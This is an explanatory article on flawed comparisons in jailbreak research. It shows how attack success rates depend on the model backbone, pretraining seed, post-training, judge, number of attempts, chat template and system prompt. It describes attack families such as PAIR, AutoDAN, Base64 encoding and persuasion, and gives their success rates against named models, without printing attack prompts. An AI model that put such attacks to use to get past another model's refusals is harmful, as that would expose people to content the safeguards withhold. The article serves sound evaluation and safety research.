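# Confounded model comparisons in jailbreak research: backbone, thinking mode and chat template

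## What an attack success rate compares, and what a confound is

Developers of large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or harassment. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. An attack is a method for producing such prompts, for example by rewording a request, setting it inside a story, or adding text found by automated search. The model under attack is called the target model. A defence is anything that lowers the rate at which attacks work. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-level defences, which change the model through further training or standing instructions, from system-level defences, which add filters around an unchanged model.

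To measure how often an attack works, researchers use a harmful-request benchmark, which is a list of requests, and a judge, which decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. HarmBench has 510 requests in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation; many studies use an older list called AdvBench. The judge can be a person, a rule or another language model. One crude rule looks for stock refusal phrases and counts a success whenever it finds none. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds.

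### The formula and its six arguments

With everything it depends on written out, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(D, T, B, \varphi, K, J) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k=1,\dots,K} J(r_{ik}, P_i)$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the target's $k$-th response to request $P_i$ after the attack has transformed it. The arguments are:

- $D$, the requests $P_1, \dots, P_n$;
- $T$, the method under study;
- $B$, the backbone: the trained weights, with the pretraining and post-training that produced them;
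- $\varphi$, the configuration: everything set at inference with the weights held fixed. It includes the chat template (the fixed format of role markers that turns a conversation into the token sequence a model reads), the system prompt, the thinking mode (whether the model writes a reasoning trace before its answer), the sampling settings, the token limit and the numerical precision;
- $K$, the number of attempts allowed per request;
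- $J$, the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

With $K=1$, this is one-shot scoring. With a larger $K$, it is best-of-K scoring, and a request that succeeds once in a hundred tries then counts as much as one that succeeds every time.

Published definitions usually use fewer symbols. Mazeika and colleagues write the rate as a function of the behaviour, the method and the target, with the token limit as a subscript. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes the judge and the attempts explicit. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a symbol for the configuration but drops it when there is only one configuration. This is fair within one study, but two studies that both drop the symbol may have used different configurations.

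Setting $T$ to "leave the request alone" gives the baseline. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) base their whole measurement on it in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sending each original request (the seed prompt) and its transformed version (the attack prompt) to the same model under the same inference conditions. Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the attacks added 7.57 percentage points. The second figure alone would make their effect look more than twice as large. Baselines also differ a good deal between models. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to three small open models, and with a larger Qwen3 model as the judge, 24% of the requests worked on Vicuna-7B and none on Llama 2-7B or Qwen3-8B.

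### Three claims in one table

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a research team that tests a new jailbreak and an existing one on the same system and gets attack success rates of 65% and 40%, respectively. A reader could draw at least three conclusions from these results.

The descriptive claim is that the new method had a higher success rate on these requests, with this judge. Only an arithmetic error could make this claim wrong.

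The causal claim is that the new method is better on this model, meaning that replacing the old method with the new one raises the rate when nothing else changes. This claim depends on everything else having stayed the same. The table would look the same if the new method had been given ten attempts per request and the old one only one.

The general claim is that the new method is better on any model, including untested and future ones. This requires the causal claim to hold on several backbones, and those backbones to resemble the untested ones in whatever way matters to the attack. A table of results for one model cannot establish this, even if its two rows are carefully matched.

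Chouldechova and colleagues divide claims slightly differently, into descriptive, inferential and evaluative ones. An inferential claim generalizes from the tested requests to the wider population of requests they represent. An evaluative claim adds the judgement that the measured quantity is a good indicator of superiority. A medical treatment with better survival may still have worse side effects or be unaffordable, and an attack with a higher success rate may need far more computation.

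### Estimates and estimands

Much of their argument relies on a medical comparison. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. Doctors care about those percentages because they estimate the survival probabilities in the population that will receive the treatment. The quantity being estimated is the estimand. Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care. A huge sample and a tiny p-value would not make the comparison useful, because the two estimands are different quantities and nobody wanted to know the difference between them.

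For a jailbreak the estimand is an attack success probability. In the one-shot case it is

$$\alpha(T; B, \varphi) = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(r, P) = 1 \,\right]$$

the chance that a request $P$, drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests, gets a response $r$ that meets a stated criterion $s$. To define it, a study has to fix three things, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model: the success criterion, the distribution of requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and may spend. The experiment then works with stand-ins. The judge $J$ stands in for $s$, and the benchmark list $D$ stands in for $\mathcal{D}$.

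On this account, two ASRs support a comparison when two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands be comparable, so that a difference between them would bear on the claim at issue. It fails when one attack gets a single response per request and another gets the best of 392, a case the paper takes from the published literature. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR measure its own estimand soundly. It fails when the judge errs more often on one model's outputs than on another's, or when the requests do not match their label. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests that an earlier evaluation had filed under prohibited political activities. By their reading of the relevant OpenAI policy, complying with one of the ten would have been a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Yet the earlier evaluation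 had reported success rates above 80% in that category as a finding about safety.

Running the same procedure twice does not guarantee either condition. If a developer has trained a new model on the benchmark itself, the test no longer measures the same thing in the new model as in the old one. The procedures also don't always have to be identical. A study of toxic speech in Canada, for example, needs one definition but two instruments, one for English and one for French. The estimands have to match, and holding settings equal is usually the practical way to achieve that.

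### Confounds and their neighbours

A confound is a factor that both changes together with the method under study and affects the outcome, so a reader credits its effect to the method. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna at a sampling temperature of 0.8 and Qwen3-8B at 0.6 (temperature governs how random the model's word choices are). This difference doesn't confound a comparison of two attacks on Vicuna, since both ran at 0.8. But it is a possible confound for the claim that Vicuna is weaker than Qwen3-8B because of its training, since temperature changes with the model. Vicuna had the highest overall attack success rate under all three of their judging procedures, and they rightly decline to say why, because the models differ in design, training and generation settings.

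A comparison can be confounded even when each success rate in it is valid. The success probability of attack A on model X is a well-defined estimand, and so is that of attack B on model Y. But even if we measured both without error, their difference would not be the effect of choosing A over B, because the models also differ.

Sampling noise, unlike a confound, is variation that comes from using a finite number of requests and from randomness in the model's answers. For a true rate $p$ measured one-shot on $n$ independently drawn requests, the standard error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 4.9 percentage points at a rate of 60% and 100 requests. Noise shrinks as $n$ grows and shows up as differences between repeated runs, whereas a confound stays the same size however many requests the researchers add and recurs each time they repeat the same flawed comparison.

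Measurement error is the difference between the judge's verdict and the correct verdict under the success criterion. It can distort a single rate, even when nothing is being compared, but it is sometimes hard to separate from confounding. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the target generates could shift ASR by up to 30% under the refusal-phrase rules of earlier work, so they fixed the token limit to stop this from distorting comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues reply that the token limit is less a confounding factor than a symptom of a bad judge, because adding words to the end of a harmful answer does not normally make it harmless. Both points can be right. If two studies use different limits, the limit confounds their measured rates by affecting the judge's errors. Fixing the limit removes this difference between the studies but does not make the judge more reliable.

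An interaction means that a method's effect differs from one backbone or configuration to another. It is a real feature of the attacks and models, so a flawless experiment would still find it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran 30 published attacks on ten models with one benchmark and one judge. On GPT-5.1, attacks that draw many candidate prompts and keep the best had an average success rate of 50.9%, against 26.8% for attacks that revise a prompt based on the target's answers. On GPT-4 the order reversed, with 45.0% for the first group and 71.5% for the second. The attacks kept the settings of their original papers, so the two groups did not have equal budgets. But those settings were the same on both models, and a budget advantage alone should favour the same group on both.

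### Two attacks on two models

Suppose one paper reports that attack A succeeds on 60% of requests against model X. Another reports 35% for attack B against model Y. The benchmark, configuration, attempts and judge are the same. A seems to be better by 25 points. Now fill in the two cells that nobody ran:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% (reported) | 20% (not run) |
| Attack B | 75% (not run) | 35% (reported) |

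B is better by 15 points on X and by 15 points on Y. The apparent lead of A splits into two parts:

$$60 - 35 = (60 - 75) + (75 - 35) = -15 + 40 = 25$$

In the first bracket only the attack changes, so the difference of −15 is the method effect. In the second only the model changes, so the difference of +40 is the backbone effect. Model X is much easier to break, and testing A on it raised A's success rate. Changing the model first and the attack second gives the same split, because this example has no interaction between attack and model.

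A confidence interval will not reveal the mistake. With 100 requests in each reported cell, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 38 points, well above zero. With 10,000 requests in each, it narrows to about 24 to 26 points, which makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

A reader cannot work out the method effect from the two reported cells. Those cells are consistent with any rate for B on X from 0% to 100%, so A's true advantage on X could be anywhere from +60 to −40 points. Narrowing that range requires running the missing cells or making assumptions about them.

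The numbers above are invented, but the results of Nguyen and colleagues contain a real example. They used a Qwen3 model to score how specific and convincing each response was. By that measure, an attack based on persuasion techniques succeeded on 22% of requests against Llama 2 and 100% against Vicuna. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by genetic search, succeeded on 0% and 64%. If one paper had published only AutoDAN on Vicuna and another only persuasion on Llama 2, AutoDAN would have appeared to lead by 42 points, although it trails by 22 points on Llama 2 and by 36 on Vicuna. Here, how the 42 points divide between method and backbone depends on which model is used to compare the methods. If they are compared on Vicuna, the method accounts for −36 points and the backbone for 78. If they are compared on Llama 2, the figures are −22 and 64. The 14-point difference between the two method effects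 is the interaction, and because of it the method's effect can only be given for a specific model.

On Qwen3-8B, AutoDAN succeeded on 46% of requests and the persuasion attack on 36%. That gap is five requests out of 50, well within sampling noise. Running both attacks on the same backbone removes one confound, but the number of attempts is still another, because the persuasion attack was scored on the best of five outputs and AutoDAN on a single response.

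### Why the problem is common

Copying a rival method's published success rate is easier than rerunning the method, which takes computing time and engineering. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, observe that later papers commonly treat a published headline rate as the representative baseline for an attack. That rate may not be typical of the attack even on the model used to measure it. Maple and colleagues ran nine variants of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt, against Mistral-7B. The best variant reached 69% and the average was 39.7%. If an author copies the 69% into a table of results on another model, the figure still reflects the original backbone, the original judge and the most favourable settings.

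Fang and colleagues list one published rate for each of their 30 attacks, but the rates come from four target models, two benchmarks and seven kinds of judge, including human raters. MAJIC's 94.5% was measured on GPT-4o with Llama-2-13B as the judge, while PAIR's 62.0% was measured on GPT-4 with GPT-4 as the judge. Ranking the attacks by these rates would mix differences between attacks with differences between models and judges.

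A published attack success rate can be accurate for its own setup and still be a poor guide to results in other setups. When Fang and colleagues reran attacks with each paper's model, benchmark and settings, and its judge where feasible, their results differed from the published rates by 5.7 percentage points on average. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because they did a second round of repairs on reruns that fell well short. Maple, Yucel and colleagues tested old attacks on a different set of models and could not reproduce some published rates. They attribute this partly to differing definitions of success and partly to the models, since newer ones may resist attacks that worked on their predecessors.

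Maple, Yucel and colleagues find that researchers generally choose the target models in jailbreak benchmarks for convenience, by precedent or to suit a particular experiment. *DETAM* (2025), a defence paper, uses Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-13B as its main targets, "following previous studies", and adds newer models as a further check. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September 2026) still includes two models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, alongside Llama-3.1-8B. There are decent reasons to use such models, since small open models are cheap to run and some attacks need access to the weights. If every paper used the same two models in the same way, results would even be easier to compare between papers, but they would support only a very narrow general claim.

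Papers do not all set up the same model in the same way. Llama 2 originally came with a recommended safety system prompt, which its developer later withdrew. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* states that it leaves the prompt out. Another paper may include it, and both will still report their results in a column headed "Llama-2-7B-chat". *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) makes the same point about attacks, since papers may use the same attack name but a different helper model, decoding setting, query budget or judge.

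Readers often cannot find out which settings a paper used. Fang and colleagues note that some papers omit details of decoding and retries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR were frequently ambiguous and that the released code often did not include the ASR calculation. Of the 28 studies surveyed in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), 20 evaluate attacks by ASR alone, so a single percentage is often the only result readers can compare across papers. Researchers can seldom correct a comparison afterwards unless the original team kept very detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because reanalysing the existing logs was not enough.

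## How the backbone shapes which attacks work

A real backbone results from many choices and some chance, though the worked example of two attacks on two models treated "the model" as one thing. Two models can share most of their development history and still be vulnerable to different attacks.

### The levels of a backbone

Developers first pretrain a network to predict text from a large corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has learned little about refusing. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. Many developers then train the model on preferences, using pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a separate reward model to score answers, while direct preference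 optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs.

Two backbones can therefore match or differ at several levels:

| Level | What can differ | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Architecture, tokenizer, the developer's whole procedure | Llama 2 and Mistral-7B |
| Size | Number of parameters | A 7B and a 13B model of one family |
| Pretraining data | Sources, filtering, mixture | One architecture, two corpora |
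| Pretraining run | Starting weights, order of the data, hardware noise | One corpus, two runs |
| Post-training | Example answers, preference pairs, method | Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, both built on Llama 2 |

Models from different families usually differ in tokenizer, pretraining corpus, pretraining run and post-training. Llama 2 and Mistral-7B differ in all four, so researchers can't attribute a gap between their attack success rates to any one of them. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat differ only in post-training, but that includes both the training examples and the training method.

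The base model named on a model card may not identify the exact weights that were fine-tuned. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the post-training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), starting from the base weights named on its model card. Across harmful prompts, their copy's refusal rates correlated with those of Ai2's DPO model at 0.81, while two of their own copies correlated at 0.93. They compared the weights and found that Ai2 had fine-tuned a different branch in the same repository. When they started again from that branch, the correlation with Ai2's model rose to 0.95. A researcher who trained a defence on the named weights and compared it with Ai2's assistant would unknowingly have compared models with different base weights.

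### How the backbone reaches the success rate

The simplest way a backbone affects attack results is through how often it refuses undisguised harmful requests. If a model already answers many of them, almost any attack will appear to work on it.

A model's safety training data also affects which attacks work on it. Developers often include known jailbreaks in the examples that teach refusal, and Tülu 3, Ai2's open post-training recipe, includes jailbreaks that users wrote in the wild. Before testing models made with this recipe, Chang and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped heavily with the training data. For human-written jailbreaks, they discarded a whole attack template if any of its prompts overlapped, which removed 18 of 114 templates. Few evaluations are this careful. When a new attack beats an old one on a recent model, part of the lead may exist only because the safety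 data included the old attack and was collected before the new one appeared.

A model's ability can raise or lower an attack's success rate. Some attacks encode or disguise the request, so the model must decode it before answering. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which measures how much jailbreaks reduce performance on ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Across three Claude models, decoding success correlated at 0.793 with precision on a set of graduate-level science questions. A cipher attack can therefore fail because a weak model cannot read the request, in which case the low success rate is not evidence of good safety training. A weak model may also comply but give a useless answer, which counts as a failed attack if the judge requires a useful answer and as a success if it only checks for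 a refusal.

Model families use different tokenizers, which split text into the units a model processes. An attack that scrambles spelling or appends a string found by search therefore gives each family a different input. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers would have to pretrain the same model twice with different tokenizers, but a second pretraining run changes a model's weaknesses even when the tokenizer stays the same.

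### Floor and ceiling effects

Methods look alike on a backbone that refuses or answers nearly everything, because their scores cluster near 0% or 100%. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 15 scored 0% and the average was 9.13%. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, no attack scored below 50%.

A simple model shows how much this can hide. Suppose the log-odds of success are the sum of a term for the backbone and a term for the attack:

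$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = u_B + v_T$$

If one attack is stronger than another by 1 on this scale on every backbone, the gap between their success rates can still vary by backbone. When the weaker attack succeeds on 50% of requests, the stronger succeeds on 73%, a gap of 23 points. The gap is only about 2 points when the weaker succeeds on 1% and the stronger on 2.7%, or when they succeed on 97% and 98.9%. On a benchmark of 100 requests, that is about two requests.

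A tie at zero is therefore weak evidence that two attacks are equally strong. If 100 independent requests all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. A target with a baseline near zero is a poor test of a defence, because there is almost nothing to lower. The percentage scale can also make attack and backbone appear to interact, because the stronger attack's lead in percentage points varies with the backbone even if its lead in log-odds stays the same. This effect cannot reverse the order of two attacks, so a real reversal needs another explanation.

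Recent models are near the floor for some attacks and not for others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that h4rm3l, a family of fixed prompt transformations, had a success rate near zero on both models in its title. Attacks that revise the prompt after seeing the model's reply did better. Someone who had tested only the fixed transformations would have seen hardly any difference between the two models. On the two attack families that the red team also ran against Fable 5.1, the rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The highest rate thus belonged to the newest model, and a shared name did not bring a similar rate. (These rates divide by attempts, not by requests, so they are not directly comparable with the ASR used elsewhere.)

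### When the same training is run again

Benchmarks usually test one checkpoint (one saved set of weights), and readers attribute the result to the model's data and safety training. Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained for research on training data. It covers 25 data recipes, each a corpus with its own sources, filtering and mixture. For each recipe, they took three 1-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens with a different random seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave every base model the same SFT and DPO twice, with two post-training seeds that change only the order of the examples. This made 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

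Each model produced 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks. The WildGuard classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not. A model's vulnerability on a prompt is the share of its responses that were not refusals. Every model therefore has a profile of 3,212 numbers, and the correlation between two profiles measures whether the same prompts break both models.

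| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Prompts that work at least 9 times in 10 on one model and also on the other | Leads of 10–20 points between templates that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation 5.4 times as much as the further step of changing the data recipe. The three correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. All 150 models have the same architecture, size and post-training recipe, so the correlation of 0.78 can't be assumed to hold for any two language models.

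#### Correcting for noise

With only 20 responses per prompt, each vulnerability is an estimate, and random error would keep even two identical models from correlating at 1. The team removed this error with Spearman's correction:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the raw correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and $\rho$ is a model's reliability, meaning how closely its profile would match a second measurement of the same model. To estimate $\rho$, they correlated the profile from a model's odd-numbered responses with the profile from its even-numbered ones, then adjusted the result to apply to all 20 responses, since each half had only 10.

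In a first batch of twelve models from the main recipe, reliabilities were about 0.94. The correction raised the raw correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 for copies of one run and from 0.767 to 0.811 for different runs. Both rose by about 0.05, so the correction did not create the gap between them.

Agreement between any two models is also partly trivial, because every model tends to refuse the bluntest requests and comply with the strongest templates. Part of the prompt set crosses 300 requests with 91 attack templates, so the team could estimate each template's strength and each request's difficulty for a given model and subtract both. On these prompts, the subtraction widened the gap in agreement between copies of one run and different runs, which grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The similarity between copies of one run lies largely in which templates work with which requests.

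#### Rerunning from the same seed

To test whether reusing a seed reproduces a model's weaknesses, the team pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, on the team's own hardware. Models built on the reruns correlated with the original's models, and with each other, at 0.844 on average. The correlation was 0.814 for models built on runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models built on copies of the same run. In two further runs, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order with an original run produced no measurable increase in correlation.

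This happens because graphics processors do not add numbers in a fixed order. In a separate test, runs with the same seed and code had slightly different weights after one training step, and the differences then grew. Two laboratories that want the same backbone therefore have to use the same weights file, because a published seed is not enough to reproduce it.

The researchers also examined the models' internal activations. Earlier work had found that much of a model's tendency to refuse lies along a single direction in these activations, so each prompt has a value along that direction. The researchers replaced a model's value on each prompt with one derived from another run of the same recipe. This closed 49% of the gap between the correlation of two different runs and that of two copies of one run. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike. So in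 at least one recipe, about half of the difference between runs is associated with how strongly each prompt triggers refusal in each run.

#### Which attack comes out best

For jailbreak research, the effect on attack rankings matters most. The best of the 91 attack templates on one model remained the best in 67% of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so a change at the top could mean that several templates were nearly tied, but the reversals in the table suggest that near-ties are not the full explanation. A lead of 10 to 20 points, which many papers would report as a clear win, reversed in a quarter of cases on another run of the same recipe. Leads above 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time, compared with 0.05% between copies of one run.

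The tenth of prompts that most often broke one model worked about 93% as well on another model trained with the same recipe, so an attacker would hardly notice the difference. Effective prompts mostly stay effective, but which of them works best is much less stable. A careful comparison of two attacks on one checkpoint can show that the choice of attack caused the difference in success there, and still fail to predict which attack would do better if the model were pretrained again. Since the order can change even between runs of one recipe, a ranking that changes between Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3 is hardly surprising.

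#### Which prompts, and how many

The correlations show which prompts break a model but don't measure how often it breaks overall, since one model could be twice as vulnerable as another on every prompt and still correlate with it perfectly. For the overall rate, the data recipe mattered more than the base model. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models in average vulnerability, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%.

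The intervals around these shares are very wide, from 12% to 70% for the recipe and from 16% to 59% for the base model. The shares also depend on the judge. When Qwen3Guard, another safety classifier, replaced WildGuard, the base model's share was 49% and the recipe's was 23%. Chang and colleagues therefore do not firmly rank the two on harmful prompts.

Comparing recipes using only one model each is unreliable. In 23.4% of cases, comparing a single model from each of two recipes gave the opposite result to comparing all six models from each. When a recipe's average vulnerability was estimated from one model, the standard error was 3.44 points, about as large as the spread between recipes. With three base models, the error fell to 1.99 points.

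#### Can the judge explain it?

WildGuard, the judge, might have produced the gap by itself. Copies of one run write very similar answers, so a mistake by the judge on one copy would probably recur on the other and make the two seem more alike. To check, two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels or the models' names. With their labels, the correlation between copies of one run was 0.156 higher than the correlation between different runs, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. With WildGuard's labels on the same responses, the difference was 0.203.

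The gap therefore remains under human labelling, at least on these four models. Its size is less certain, because the data are consistent with the judge having inflated it by as much as 0.157. The study's authors did the labelling themselves, and one of them had registered its predictions, but the gap was positive under each author's labels alone.

WildGuard was much less accurate on absolute rates. It found almost every response the authors considered compliant, but also labelled many refusals as compliance. The average vulnerability of the 150 models was 52.8% by its count and 27.8% after correction against human labels.

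#### Small models only

The largest of these models has 1 billion parameters, far fewer than any widely used assistant, and all of them share one architecture and one post-training procedure. Replacing the safety data left the gap almost unchanged (0.178 against 0.175). On the main recipe, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. It is unclear from these three sizes whether the gap shrinks further in large models. Testing this would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each of ten 7-billion-parameter pretraining runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours. For large models, the study gives reason to doubt that one checkpoint represents its training recipe, but it doesn't estimate how far off the checkpoint may be.

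### Comparing alignment methods through different models

If repeating the same training can change how attacks rank, a comparison of training methods needs matching base models. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) studies how SFT, DPO and RLHF affect the success of attacks, using seven open models without training any new ones. It tests the 520 AdvBench requests under four attacks, and varies whether the prompt includes a safety instruction and whether it includes an instruction about how the answer should begin.

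The table shows their results with both instructions present for one attack, which encodes the request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

| Model | Base model | Method | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B SFT | Mistral-7B | SFT | 96.2% |
| Mistral-7B SFT Constitutional AI | Mistral-7B | SFT | 85.2% |
| Zephyr-7B DPO | Mistral-7B | SFT, then DPO | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Anthropic | Mistral-7B | DPO | 8.3% |
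| Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 | SFT | 8.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama 2 | SFT and RLHF | 23.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama 3 | SFT and RLHF | 1.5% |

Both RLHF models are Llamas and both DPO models are Mistrals, so no analysis of the seven models can separate the effect of the training method from that of the base model. Machado and colleagues report that the RLHF models varied less when the prompt changed, and they caution that this may not hold for other changes to the prompt. It may not hold for other base models either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate was also so close to the floor under this attack that it had little room to vary.

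The SFT models were built on two bases, and their results depend heavily on the base. The two built on Mistral-7B have the highest rates in the table, while Vicuna, built on Llama 2, has a lower rate than Llama-2-7B-chat, the RLHF model with the same base. Vicuna's lower rate can't safely be credited to its training. Without the encoding, the rate was about 57% for Vicuna and 9% for Llama-2-7B-chat. (The paper prints these as 0.57 and 0.09 in a column of percentages, but the p-values beside them fit 57% and 9% far better.) Vicuna is therefore much weaker on plain requests, and it probably resists the encoded ones because it cannot read them well. The two models also learned from different post-training data, and Vicuna received its own standard system prompt instead of the cautious one given to the other six models.

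That leaves one direct before-and-after pair, because Zephyr-7B DPO is Zephyr-7B SFT with a further stage of training. Under the encoded attack, the DPO model's rate was 84 points lower than the SFT model's. When the team removed the instruction about how to begin the answer, the difference disappeared because both rates were near zero, at 0% for the SFT model and under 1% for the DPO model. Under an attack that appends a string found by search, the DPO model's rate was 76 points lower with the instruction and 21 points lower without it. The attack differed slightly between the models in this comparison, since the string had 20 tokens for the SFT model and 40 for the DPO model.

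None of this affects the study's descriptive findings. The seven models differ, and small changes to a prompt change the ASR even within a single model, where the backbone stays fixed. The study has one matched pair for testing the effect of adding DPO to SFT, and none for comparing RLHF with DPO.

The Zephyr pair also doesn't show what DPO does in general, since refusal was much stronger after DPO in Zephyr but weaker after DPO in OLMo 2 1B. Ai2 released a version of OLMo 2 1B from each stage of post-training, and Chang and colleagues ran all three on their jailbreak prompts. By WildGuard's uncorrected count, non-refusals rose from 24.8% after SFT to 38.7% after DPO and 42.8% in the final model, which also had reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model toward whichever answers the preference pairs reward, and pairs chosen for helpfulness can teach it to refuse less.

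*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses a better design. It tests DPO, used as a safety measure, and several activation-steering methods on three base models, with three random seeds each, and compares the results with the unmodified version of the same model. DPO had the lowest average ASR under both attacks tested. Harmless fine-tuning afterwards raised DPO's average ASR the most, by 0.271, but it remained the lowest.

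Researchers who train their own comparison models must also decide how much effort to spend tuning each method. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning models to compare with its own method of teaching models to reason about safety, and found that the SFT model's results depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of training examples or the amount of computation. A badly chosen learning rate could therefore make SFT look like a poor method even when the methods are compared on the same base model.

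A matched comparison also measures a method's effect only on the base model it used. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, continued pretraining a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model in six branches. The branches differed only in their last 500 million tokens, about 1% of the total. After identical SFT, they were within about one point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following. Every branch then received the same DPO on preference pairs about general helpfulness. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the branch that had ended on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the branch that had ended on safety-related text. The safety branch had not started higher, so a ceiling does not explain its smaller drop.

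The order of the texts also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two branches on the same safety text and the same web text, and the branch trained on the safety text last lost far less refusal. A developer who tested the branches after SFT would have considered them interchangeable and then measured different effects of DPO.

These tests used plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and the safety branch also refused more harmless prompts. The two branches' answers differed at most weakly when scored by a harmful-content classifier. The advantage also shrank from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion, as the same 500 million tokens became a smaller part of the total. A final window of that size would probably make little difference in a model pretrained on trillions of tokens.

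## Chat templates and system prompts

Two laboratories can use the same weights and the same request and still give the model different input, because their chat templates may differ. A chat template puts markers around each request before it reaches the model. It may also add a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's words. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists chat templates among the settings that researchers have not standardized and often do not report clearly.

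### From a conversation to tokens

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and a text. But a language model reads a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, so the chat template has to convert the list into a sequence. Suppose the list holds one message, with the role "user" and the text "Suggest a name for a grey cat". In a typical format, the sequence starts with a marker for the beginning of the text, followed by a marker that opens the user's turn, the message text, and a marker that closes the turn. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

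The model was post-trained on many sequences with this layout, and an answer always followed the last marker, so the model is likely to continue with an answer. Without that marker, it could also naturally continue with more text from the user, perhaps a remark that the cat is female. The program stops generating when the model produces a marker that closes its own turn.

Chat templates differ between model families. Llama 2's template puts one marker before the user's message and one after it, and the model's answer starts right after the second. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls using these markers chat mode. Without them the model is in text mode, where it may continue the text freely instead of following the instruction.

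When the message list has no system message, as in the example, some templates leave the system prompt out and others insert a default one, and the researcher's code can look the same in both cases. The defaults also differ. *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024), a benchmark of implementation details in jailbreak research, prints two of them. Vicuna's describes an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Llama 2's includes an instruction to answer safely and lists kinds of content to avoid. Running every model "with its default system prompt" therefore gives Llama 2 a safety instruction and Vicuna none. A template can also contain other settings, such as the switch that turns off a model's thinking mode.

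Papers use "template" to mean several things. Lyu and colleagues include the system prompt in the template. Machado and colleagues use "instruction template" for wording about how the answer should begin, which makes it part of the attack.

### Why refusals can depend on the format

Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed an influential explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), arguing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma 7B assistant opened with a single phrase 96.7% of the time. The team then compared each assistant's next-token predictions with its base model's at every position in a harmful answer. The predictions diverged strongly for the first few tokens and much less after them.

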